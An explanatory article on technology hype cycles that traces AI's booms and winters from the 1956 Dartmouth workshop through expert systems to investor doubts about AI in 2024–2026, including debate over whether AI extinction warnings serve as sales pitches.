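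Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by consensus. Early in the cycle they go mainly by the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, they look at stock-market activity, media mentions and client enquiries. Two careful analysts could easily disagree about where a technology belongs, although Gartner calls the result an "objective map". A technology's position can also depend on how it is used. In 2003, Linden and Fenn suggested that speech recognition might be on the slope of enlightenment in call centres and still in the trough on desktop computers.

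The chart does not measure how capable a technology is or how fast it is improving, so it cannot be used to test the claim that progress is accelerating. It also doesn't measure attention on a common scale, because a niche technology at its peak may attract less attention than a popular one. Equal distances along the curve don't represent equal times either. Linden and Fenn thought the fastest technologies would complete the cycle in two to four years and the slowest in one or two decades.

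### How many technologies complete the curve

Linden and Fenn expected most technologies to go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, because people's attitudes follow the same pattern whatever the technology. But they also allowed many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, go through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly. "Ghosts" stay in the trough for years, and other technologies disappear before they reach the plateau. With these exceptions, almost any history fits the curve, so it is of little use for predicting what will happen to a technology.

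Researchers have found the pattern only inconsistently. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the theories behind both curves and combined Gartner's reports from several years to see how technologies had moved. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for evidence of the cycle in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports.

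The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), an article republished by Machine Learning Times. He found that few technologies had gone through an identifiable cycle, and that Gartner had missed most of the important ones early on. Of the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming had become so common that nobody noticed it, while emergent computing had disappeared. Speech recognition had looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

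The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. If every technology that recovers also reaches widespread use, these two figures imply the following shares.

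| Path | Share of technologies |
|---|---|
| Fall into the trough and recover | about 20% |
| Fall into the trough and do not recover | about 30% |
| Never fall into the trough | about 50% |

The last group includes successes such as cloud computing, solar power and social media, which spread without a general bust. It also includes technologies that faded before they attracted much enthusiasm. The Economist's two figures do not show how much of the group each kind makes up.

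The count may overstate how many technologies fail, because a technology can disappear from the charts under one name and succeed under another. In the 1990s, for example, parts of machine learning and statistics merged into "data mining". Some technologies may also recover later, as AI did. But the data are also biased towards the hype cycle, because Gartner's analysts expected technologies to follow the curve when they placed them on it, and mostly chose technologies that people were already excited about. If only a fifth complete the cycle even in these data, it is unlikely to be the normal path.

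*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 analysis of 151 emerging technologies that found the opposite, with most passing through all five phases. The disagreement may come from how each study chose its technologies and what it counted as a recovery. Until someone applies the same rules to both lists, The Economist's estimate is better treated as a rough figure than as a law.

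Even so, a trough is poor evidence that success will follow. By The Economist's count, most technologies do not go through an expensive build-out, a huge bust and a slow revival. The economics writer Noah Smith predicted that AI would follow this pattern, as he believed every other technology had.

### Why expectations overshoot

Gartner's curve describes a pattern but does little to explain its causes. Sociologists have studied how promises about a technology affect its development, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveys this field. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observe that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when its developers need money but cannot yet show that it is useful.

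Suppose a laboratory promises a battery that will double the range of electric cars. It wins a grant on that promise and must then meet targets by certain dates. Rival laboratories now have to promise as much to win grants, and carmakers start planning models around the new battery. If the battery then improves range by 20%, the funders are disappointed, although they would have welcomed the same result if nobody had promised 100%. Because disappointment depends on the gap between promise and result, it can set in even while the technology is improving faster than ever.

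Hydrogen cars followed a similar pattern in the 2000s. Melton and colleagues described how government funding and press coverage rose, but almost no cars reached the market.

Expectations can also help to bring about what people expect. Investors use the consultants' charts to judge how far a technology has developed. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine contrast this use with research on the "performative force of expectations", meaning their power to change what people do. During the internet boom of the 1990s, telecoms companies expected enormous demand and spent billions on fibre-optic cables. Many investors lost their money, but the cables became part of today's internet.

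*Modeling Hype* uses a computer model to test whether such feedback is enough to produce a hype cycle. In the model, expectations respond to a technology's performance, media attention amplifies them, and adoption brings in money for further improvement. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshot much as they do in Gartner's account. This shows that feedback could produce a hype cycle, but not how often real technologies follow one.

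Nearly everyone involved has a reason to make strong claims. A researcher who promises a cure may win funding ahead of one who promises a slightly better test. Start-ups have to attract staff and capital before their product works, and their early investors can sell at a better price while expectations are high. Journalists find more readers for a revolution or a fiasco than for a small improvement. Analysts profit too. WHYY's *Believe the hype* says Gartner charges $7,500 for its detailed report. Cautious people lose money or attention immediately, while people whose promises fail may lose little, because by then years have passed and they are working on something else.

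### Warnings that advertise

Critics can gain from hype too. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who warns that an advertising company can control people's minds has accepted the company's sales pitch about how well its adverts work. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that critical researchers often chose to study the latest hyped technologies, which few people used yet, instead of those already doing harm.

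Writers now also use the word for warnings from AI companies themselves. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such warnings present the companies' work as supremely important and in need of unprecedented investment, though he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. Jones blamed journalists in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) for repeating the percentages without asking for evidence.

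The usual reply is that people worried about this long before they had anything to sell. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call the warnings a corporate publicity stunt, because the concerns were decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Good and Vinge, for example, raised the problem of controlling superhuman machines, and neither had an AI product. Some of today's warnings also come with requests that could cost the companies money. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

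This reply convincingly answers the charge that companies invented the danger, but a sincere warning can still help to sell a product. Serazio (2026) makes this more careful argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Customers who hear that AI could end civilisation may conclude that it can handle their email, whether or not the speaker intended that. Serazio also accepts that the risk may be real.

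Whether a particular warning is true depends on evidence about AI, so none of this helps anyone judge it. METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, so Jones went too far in writing that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement.

### Waves, bubbles, winters and plateaus

People often talk about falling share prices, fading interest and stalled research as if they were the same event. They can happen separately.

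| Event | What happens | Example | What did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype wave | Expectations rise and fall | The semantic web, a plan to make web pages understandable to software | No stock-market crash of its own, and no AI winter |
| Financial bubble | Prices rise far above what future earnings justify, then collapse | Internet shares around 2000 | No halt in internet technology, and no AI winter |
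| AI winter | Funding, jobs and interest in AI fall sharply for years | The 1970s | No crash in AI shares, since there was hardly an AI industry to invest in |
| Technical plateau | Performance stops improving | The speed of airliners since 1958 | No collapse in air travel or in interest in it |

The internet example was also a hype wave, since futurologists had predicted that people would soon do all their shopping online. But a bubble can form without a hype wave. American house prices, for example, soared and collapsed in the 2000s although no new kind of house had appeared.

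Share prices can be a misleading guide to a technology's progress. According to the New Statesman (2024), technology shares had lost almost 80% of their peak value by October 2002, but internet use kept growing. Investors had correctly expected the internet to matter but misjudged how much particular companies would earn from it, and how soon.

One of these events can still cause another. If a technology stops improving, its funders may lose patience and cause a winter. A stock-market crash can also cause one by cutting off money for research that was going well. A winter may then slow technical progress, so a later observer sees all of them at once and cannot easily tell which came first.

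Expectations of AI fell in 2024, but technical progress did not plateau. In June, Gartner reported that generative AI, which produces text and images, had passed the peak of inflated expectations, as 404 Media described in *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. The Economist published an article on AI's loss of hype in August. That year, AI models began to improve faster on both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon.

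## AI's first two booms and winters, 1956 to 1993

Most accounts of AI before 1993 describe two booms, each followed by a winter, the first from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to 1993. Few dispute the second winter. But the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the first did not happen, because the field kept growing throughout the 1970s. Whether it counts as a winter depends partly on whether one looks at funding, jobs or interest in AI, which did not always fall at the same time.

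### Search programs and their sponsors

The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation contributed $7,500, although one of its directors was sceptical.

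Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the workshop with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. Like many AI programs of the next fifteen years, it worked by search. It tried possible steps, then the steps that could follow each of those, until it reached its goal. It used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to choose which steps to try first. Simon soon forecast machines that could do any human job.

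The US Air Force paid for most of this early work. From 1962 the main sponsor was ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later renamed DARPA. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and did not ask researchers to commit to specific results. MIT's AI project began in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In the 1960s, ARPA gave a larger computing project at MIT $2.3 million a year, about a third of which went to AI.

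The programs worked best in tiny artificial worlds. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for a 1971 thesis, answered typed questions about coloured blocks on a simulated table. Researchers hoped its methods would extend to ordinary language, but they did not. In another essay, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports that Winograd later admitted to carefully scripting the famous demonstration. The program had never worked reliably, even with blocks.

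### The perceptron and the XOR limit

With funding from the US Navy, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a machine that learned from examples instead of searching. His room-sized perceptron had 400 light sensors. It multiplied each signal by a weight, added up the results and answered yes if the total passed a threshold. When it was wrong, it adjusted the weights.

Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a New York Times headline from July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt encouraged this sort of coverage. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he claimed it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line.

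In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some simple functions. The best-known example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A hallway light with a switch at each end works like this, because flipping either switch always changes the light.

Suppose the two inputs have weights *a* and *b*, and the perceptron answers yes when the total is greater than a threshold *t*. To compute XOR, it would have to meet all four of these requirements.

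| First input | Second input | Total | Correct answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | *t* is 0 or more |
| 1 | 0 | *a* | yes | *a* is greater than *t* |
| 0 | 1 | *b* | yes | *b* is greater than *t* |
| 1 | 1 | *a* + *b* | no | *a* + *b* is no greater than *t* |

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, the sum is also greater than *t*, which breaks the last requirement. No weights can meet all the requirements, so training cannot find any that do.

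A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output is yes when the first unit responds and the second doesn't. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could overcome many of the limits, but doubted that anyone could train such networks. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* argues that funders and other researchers heard only that perceptrons don't work, and wrongly concluded that all neural networks were a dead end.

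Neural networks were out of favour for more than a decade. But the proof did not apply to search programs, which most leading AI laboratories were working on, so it cannot explain a decline in AI as a whole.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

During the Cold War, American agencies wanted computers to translate Russian scientific texts. In a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, a computer produced clear English sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." Ten years later, the agencies asked a committee known as ALPAC to assess machine translation.

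ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) printed the output of four newer systems on an article about space biology. The Russian name for guinea pigs literally means "little sea pigs", and one system translated it as "the maritime piglets". Another printed alternatives, such as "earth/land/soil", for readers to choose between. In a test with physics texts, people reading raw machine output were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editors could correct the output, but at Georgetown this took slightly longer and cost more than translating from scratch.

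The committee also found no shortage of translators that would justify the expense. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. ALPAC recommended funding tools for human translators and, separately, basic research into language.

In *ALPAC* (1996), a history of the report, John Hutchins criticises the committee for comparing these samples with the 1954 sentences. The demonstration system translated only a small, selected set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate ordinary text. The criticism is fair, but the same difference means the 1954 success proved little about whether machines could translate ordinary text.

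ALPAC put government spending on machine translation at about $20 million. Hutchins thinks research in the United States received closer to $12–13 million, because the total included other projects and computer equipment. He says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though a project at Wayne State University continued until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975.

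Confidence had begun to fall before the report appeared. Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and the Air Force cut its spending from $2.0 million in 1964 to $0.7 million in 1965.

### Lighthill and the cuts of the 1970s

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider to AI, to survey the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found respectable results in two areas, advanced automation and computer models of the nervous system. He was much more critical of research on general-purpose robots and problem-solvers, which was supposed to join the two areas into a single science. Without that link, he saw little reason to treat AI as one field.

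His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program looking for a proof has ten possible moves at every step and can check a million sequences a second.

| Steps in the proof | Possible sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | about 3 million years |

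A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time. Heuristics that reduce the ten moves to two good ones help far more, because the program can then search all 20 steps in about a second. But Lighthill observed that good heuristics depended on detailed human knowledge of a particular problem, so they offered no route to general intelligence. His example of a successful program was DENDRAL, which used chemists' knowledge to work out the structure of molecules.

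An overview published with the report says it caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Haigh argues that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, the report was partly a result of the council's doubts as well as a cause of the cuts.

The US Congress had already responded to the Vietnam War by restricting military funding of research without a clear military use. DARPA moved money out of robotics and asked for more definite results. It also spent $3 million a year for five years on speech recognition, aiming for a system that could understand 1,000 words. One system, HARPY, may have exceeded the target, but DARPA's managers and the researchers disagreed about the tests, and the agency did not fund the planned second phase.

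These changes were unwelcome, but funding did not collapse across the field. The National Research Council found that DARPA's payments to the three leading universities, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, hardly fell.

### Expert systems

The second boom grew out of the kind of program that Lighthill had praised. An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge, written as if-then rules, to a narrow problem. For example, a program that checks computer orders might contain these made-up rules:

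1. If the order has more than two disk drives, add a second controller.
2. If the order has two controllers, use the large cabinet.
3. If the order uses the large cabinet and the customer is in Europe, add a 240-volt power unit.

If a French customer orders four drives, rule 1 adds a controller, which triggers rule 2. The large cabinet then triggers rule 3. Knowledge engineers wrote such rules by interviewing experts, then tested them on sample cases and corrected the mistakes. MYCIN, an early system for diagnosing infections, had about 600 rules and was right in 69% of test cases, according to Defense Media Network.

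The most famous commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker DEC. It began with 480 rules for turning customers' orders into complete, working computers. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and large companies set up their own AI groups.

Governments also funded AI, partly out of fear of Japan. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could use in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake America in computing unless the US government spent heavily too. Britain started the Alvey programme, and in 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion plan. DARPA promised a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force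 pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

The National Research Council's figures show how quickly American government funding for AI research grew.

| Year | Federal funding | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $106 million | – |
| 1985 | $157 million | 49% |
| 1986 | $252 million | 60% |
| 1987 | $257 million | 2% |
| 1988 | $274 million | 7% |

Growth almost stopped in 1987, the year in which the second winter supposedly began, but funding was still at its highest in 1988.

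### The warning of 1984

Some researchers expected trouble while AI was still well funded. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the Army's vehicles failed to drive, the Fifth Generation made no progress, every start-up collapsed and nobody could get money for AI. He said some people called this an "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, but he did not think it likely.

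Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject, and Schank expected executives to blame AI when these groups failed. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the panel, thought government funding would probably continue.

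### The collapse from 1987

The market for Lisp machines failed first. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI research, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers with processors designed to run it. General-purpose workstations from Sun and others soon undercut them. Lisp machine makers failed partly because ordinary computers had improved so quickly, so their failure is weak evidence that AI itself had stopped improving.

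Expert systems had a more basic weakness, which was that a small change in the world could make their rules wrong. This is called brittleness. Suppose the company in the earlier example introduces disk drives that need no controller. Rule 1 still adds a controller, and the customer also gets an unnecessary cabinet and power unit. The program contains no information about what a controller is for, so someone has to correct the rule and check every other rule that depends on it.

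By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even if each cost $150,000 a year, together they would have cost about $9 million, far less than the savings DEC reported. But a smaller company that saved $1 million using five such specialists would have kept only $250,000 after paying them. Many companies could not find specialists because the boom had created a shortage and driven up wages.

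Strategic Computing also fell short. Its speech research went well, but DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987 and then shifted to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction. The Fifth Generation project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. DARPA's budget for basic information science, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

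Events only partly followed Drew McDermott's scenario, although Haigh writes that they unfolded "just as described". Some start-ups flourished, and by 1997 companies were still using more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems. But McDermott was right that people would rename their work. Many users adopted the less ambitious term "knowledge-based systems".

### How deep the winters were

The dates of each boom and winter depend heavily on the indicator.

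| Indicator | Start | Peak | Trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| American funding for machine translation | 1954, first National Science Foundation grant | 1964, by Air Force spending | After 1975, when the Texas project stopped |
| British support for AI | No clear date | 1972, with grant applications rising | 1973–1982 |
| Membership of the main American computing society's AI group | 1966, when it was founded | Still rising in 1978 | None in the 1970s |
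| Expert systems, by the usual dating | About 1980 | About 1987 | 1993 |
| American federal funding for AI | 1983, Strategic Computing | 1988 or later | 1996 or later, by DARPA's basic research budget |
| Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in English books | About 1980, when growth sped up | Late 1980s | 2010 or later |

The membership figures are Haigh's best evidence against a first winter. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, when it was growing faster than the association as a whole. Mentions of AI in books also rose steadily through the decade. Haigh suggests that the idea of a general winter comes from a few elite laboratories, whose researchers were most affected by DARPA's new demands and later wrote the memoirs.

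Membership figures do not measure funding, however. If funding stays level while the number of researchers triples, each has a third as much to spend, so many can struggle while the field grows. Even so, a sharp fall in funding, jobs and interest together is hard to find outside Britain and machine translation, so "winter" is a poor description of AI worldwide in the 1970s, though a reasonable one of those two cases.

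The second winter was broader, but it was not universal either. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. American patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, though looser rules on patenting algorithms probably account for part of the increase. Counts of the words "artificial intelligence" in books exaggerate the decline because, as Haigh explains in a later Communications of the ACM column, researchers who revived neural networks usually called their work machine learning.

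Speech recognition kept improving through both supposed winters. In the late 1970s, James and Janet Baker, who had worked on DARPA's speech project, built a system at IBM that could recognize 1,000 words and took about an hour to decode a sentence on a large computer. They founded their own company in 1982, and by 1990 it had a system for continuous speech that could recognize 5,000 words and ran on a personal computer.

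## Enthusiasm and doubt about AI since 2012

AI's third boom grew out of neural networks, the approach that *Perceptrons* had helped to discredit. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, their program was wrong 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google bought their start-up in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Investors and commentators have lost confidence in AI several times since, but funding, jobs and interest have never all fallen together for several years, so none of these episodes has been an AI winter.

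### Go, self-driving cars and the predicted third winter

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Many experts had expected this to take another decade, because Go has too many possible moves for a program to search them all. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth searching. Lighthill had thought that this step needed detailed human knowledge, and AlphaGo did begin by training on human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them.

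Carmakers and technology companies hoped that neural networks would soon let cars drive themselves, and some of them named dates.

| Promise | Made by | Result on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Complete autonomy in about two years | Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Teslas still needed an attentive driver |
| A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | Ford, August 2016 | Ford had no such car in service |
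| More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Elon Musk, April 2019 | Tesla had none |

Companies began to retreat from self-driving cars before the last of these promises was made. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ford's chief executive admitted a year later that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. Uber handed its self-driving unit to a rival in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

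Some observers expected a decline across AI. In a widely read blog post of May 2018, the researcher Filip Piekniewski wrote that an AI winter was well on its way, citing the crash of a self-driving Uber car and arguing that results were improving far more slowly than the computing power used to produce them. Confidence in self-driving cars did fall, and several companies eventually stopped funding their development. But in September 2018, tickets for the main machine-learning conference sold out in less than twelve minutes. Talk of a winter faded after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a model that could write fluent text on almost any subject.

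### From ChatGPT to the doubts of 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, became the main way to invest in the boom. Its share price rose 16-fold in the three years to October 2025, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* Doubts interrupted the rise at least four times.

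| Start | Trigger | What fell | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Analysts doubted that spending on AI would pay off | Nvidia's shares, by 27% | Four months | Chip sales kept growing |
| November 2024 | Reports that larger models were bringing smaller gains | The tone of commentary | Six weeks | OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model |
| January 2025 | A cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Nvidia's shares, by 17% in a day | About four weeks | Technology companies raised their spending plans |
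| August 2025 | GPT-5 and a report from MIT | Mainly the tone of commentary, and share prices briefly | Six months | Better coding models |

The reports of November 2024 were about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Both may have been right about pre-training, but headlines about AI "hitting a wall" were wrong about AI as a whole, because the first reasoning models had already appeared and capabilities were improving faster that year than before.

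DeepSeek caused a much larger fall in share prices. It had said that the final training run for one of its models cost $5.6 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. In January 2025 it released a reasoning model built on that one, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

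That conclusion follows only if Quiggin's elasticity of demand for computation is below 1, so that cheaper AI means lower total spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all planned to spend more in 2025 than in 2024, so they evidently expected otherwise. Nvidia's shares regained nearly all their losses within four weeks, but fell again that spring when the American government announced new tariffs.

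Disappointment with AI in August 2025 was partly due to high expectations. Sam Altman had said that using GPT-5 would be like talking to an expert with a doctorate. On the day of its release, a faulty switching system sent many questions to a weaker version of the model, and users complained that they missed the friendlier manner of an older one. Less than two weeks later, newspapers reported an MIT finding that 95% of companies' AI pilots had produced no return. The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell by 1.5% on 19 August. Share prices soon recovered, but commentators kept warning of a bubble, and the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund gave similar warnings in October.

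### How MIT arrived at 95%

Cambridge Judge Business School's article applies the figure to organisations, while UnHerd, an opinion site, applies it to pilot projects. The MIT report, *The GenAI Divide*, makes both claims. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior managers at conferences and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects.

They then estimated how many organisations got through each stage of adopting AI.

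| Out of 100 organisations | Custom AI tools | General chatbots such as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 60 | 80 |
| Ran a pilot | 20 | 50 |
| Put them to successful use | 5 | 40 |

The 95% figure covers every organisation that did not put a custom tool to successful use, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that ran one, a quarter succeeded. The success rate for general chatbots was 80%, though these may have brought smaller benefits.

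"Success" meant that users or managers had noticed a marked effect on productivity or profit. The measure therefore depended on what people said in interviews, and a tool that saved some time without visibly changing the accounts could count as a failure. A quarter is still a low success rate for custom tools, and it fits the other evidence that most firms were gaining little from AI in 2025, but it is very different from the result in the headlines.

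### The revival and new doubts of 2026

Enthusiasm returned in February 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic released new coding models. UnHerd reported that a post by the start-up founder Matt Shumer, "Something Big is Happening", had received 70 million page views. The UnHerd article treated the excitement as social contagion and pointed out that AI companies were paying influencers up to $600,000 to promote their products.

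Sales, unlike page views, can show whether enthusiasm for AI extends beyond viral posts. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Some customers probably bought AI for fear of missing out, but a fourteenfold increase is hard to attribute to viral posts.

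By July, doubt had spread from fringe critics to analysts, investors and AI executives, according to The New York Sun's *Cracks in the AI Boom?* Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, lists several causes of alarm that year, including the war in Iran, a crash in South Korean share prices and "circular" deals. In a circular deal, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then spends the money on its chips. American shares recovered and set new records. Chinese ones did not. The STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell by about 40% between its midyear peak and late October, a loss of roughly $480 billion that Sterling (2026) describes in *Bubble or Boom?*

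American investors became nervous again in October, this time about debt. Shares in CoreWeave, which borrows money to buy AI chips and rents them out, fell sharply, and the cost of insuring its debt against default jumped. Around the same time, the Australian data-centre company Firmus pulled back from a planned share sale. Mathis (2026), in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, quotes an economist who saw a "reassessment under way" of the returns investors expected from AI, but no disaster.

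Fund managers became much less enthusiastic about technology stocks in November, according to a Bank of America survey. The share with more technology stocks than usual exceeded the share with fewer by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October. John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, adds that a record 38% thought companies were investing too much, and that 52% expected one of the largest AI infrastructure companies to announce a spending cut within six months. But managers still held more technology stocks than usual and kept only 3.6% of their assets in cash (*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*, 2026), which suggests they were not preparing for a crash.

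Share prices are a less reliable guide to sentiment about AI, because other events moved them too. Nvidia lost about 16% of its market value, or $669 billion, in the six trading days to 19 November, far more in dollars than on the day of the DeepSeek shock. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal, as Tangermann (2026) explains in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. Interest rates were also rising, which makes borrowing more expensive and reduces the present value of profits expected years from now.

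AI shares had partly recovered by 1 December, when Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought sellers were "running out of ammunition". Three days later, the Nasdaq fell 2.4% and Nvidia fell 7.8%. One trigger was a report that Nvidia would miss a filing deadline. Another, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), was news that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target. This episode of doubt has lasted about two months so far.

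### From "is it a bubble?" to "should it be slowed?"

In the same months, many people began to ask whether AI was advancing too fast. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already called for tools to pace its development. In September, the technology journalist Kleinman (2026) wrote in *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* about how a slowdown might work. American voters elected lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres. Tangermann reports that these lawmakers will take control of Congress early next year.

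Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, recall that a year earlier "everybody was asking if AI was a bubble". Their list for November 2026 still includes the bubble, but adds self-improving AI, cyberattacks, jobs and chip sales to China.

People who want to slow AI for safety fear that it will become too capable, while people who warn of a bubble fear that it will earn too little. Both could be right, because a dangerous technology can still lose investors' money. Either concern can lead people to favor a slowdown. Only 16% of the fund managers in Bank of America's survey wanted companies to increase capital spending, but they were concerned about profit, not safety. Lower spending on chips might also slow research, which some safety campaigners would welcome, but companies could respond by cutting safety work or releasing products sooner.

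### The bubble debate in late 2026

People clearly want AI, but there could still be a bubble, because investors can overpay for a popular product, as they did with internet shares in 2000. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) collects investment figures from banks, filings and news reports. The table combines these with revenue and usage figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) and from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and its report on OpenAI.

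| Measure | Amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | More than $740 billion | – |
| Borrowing in 2026 by the same four and Oracle | $326 billion | Three times the 2025 total |
| Anthropic's revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $4.6 billion in all of 2025 |
| OpenAI's revenue, yearly rate in November 2026 | About $50 billion | About the same in September |
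| Google Cloud's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $30.7 billion | Up 103% in a year |
| Users of Google's Gemini app | 1 billion | – |

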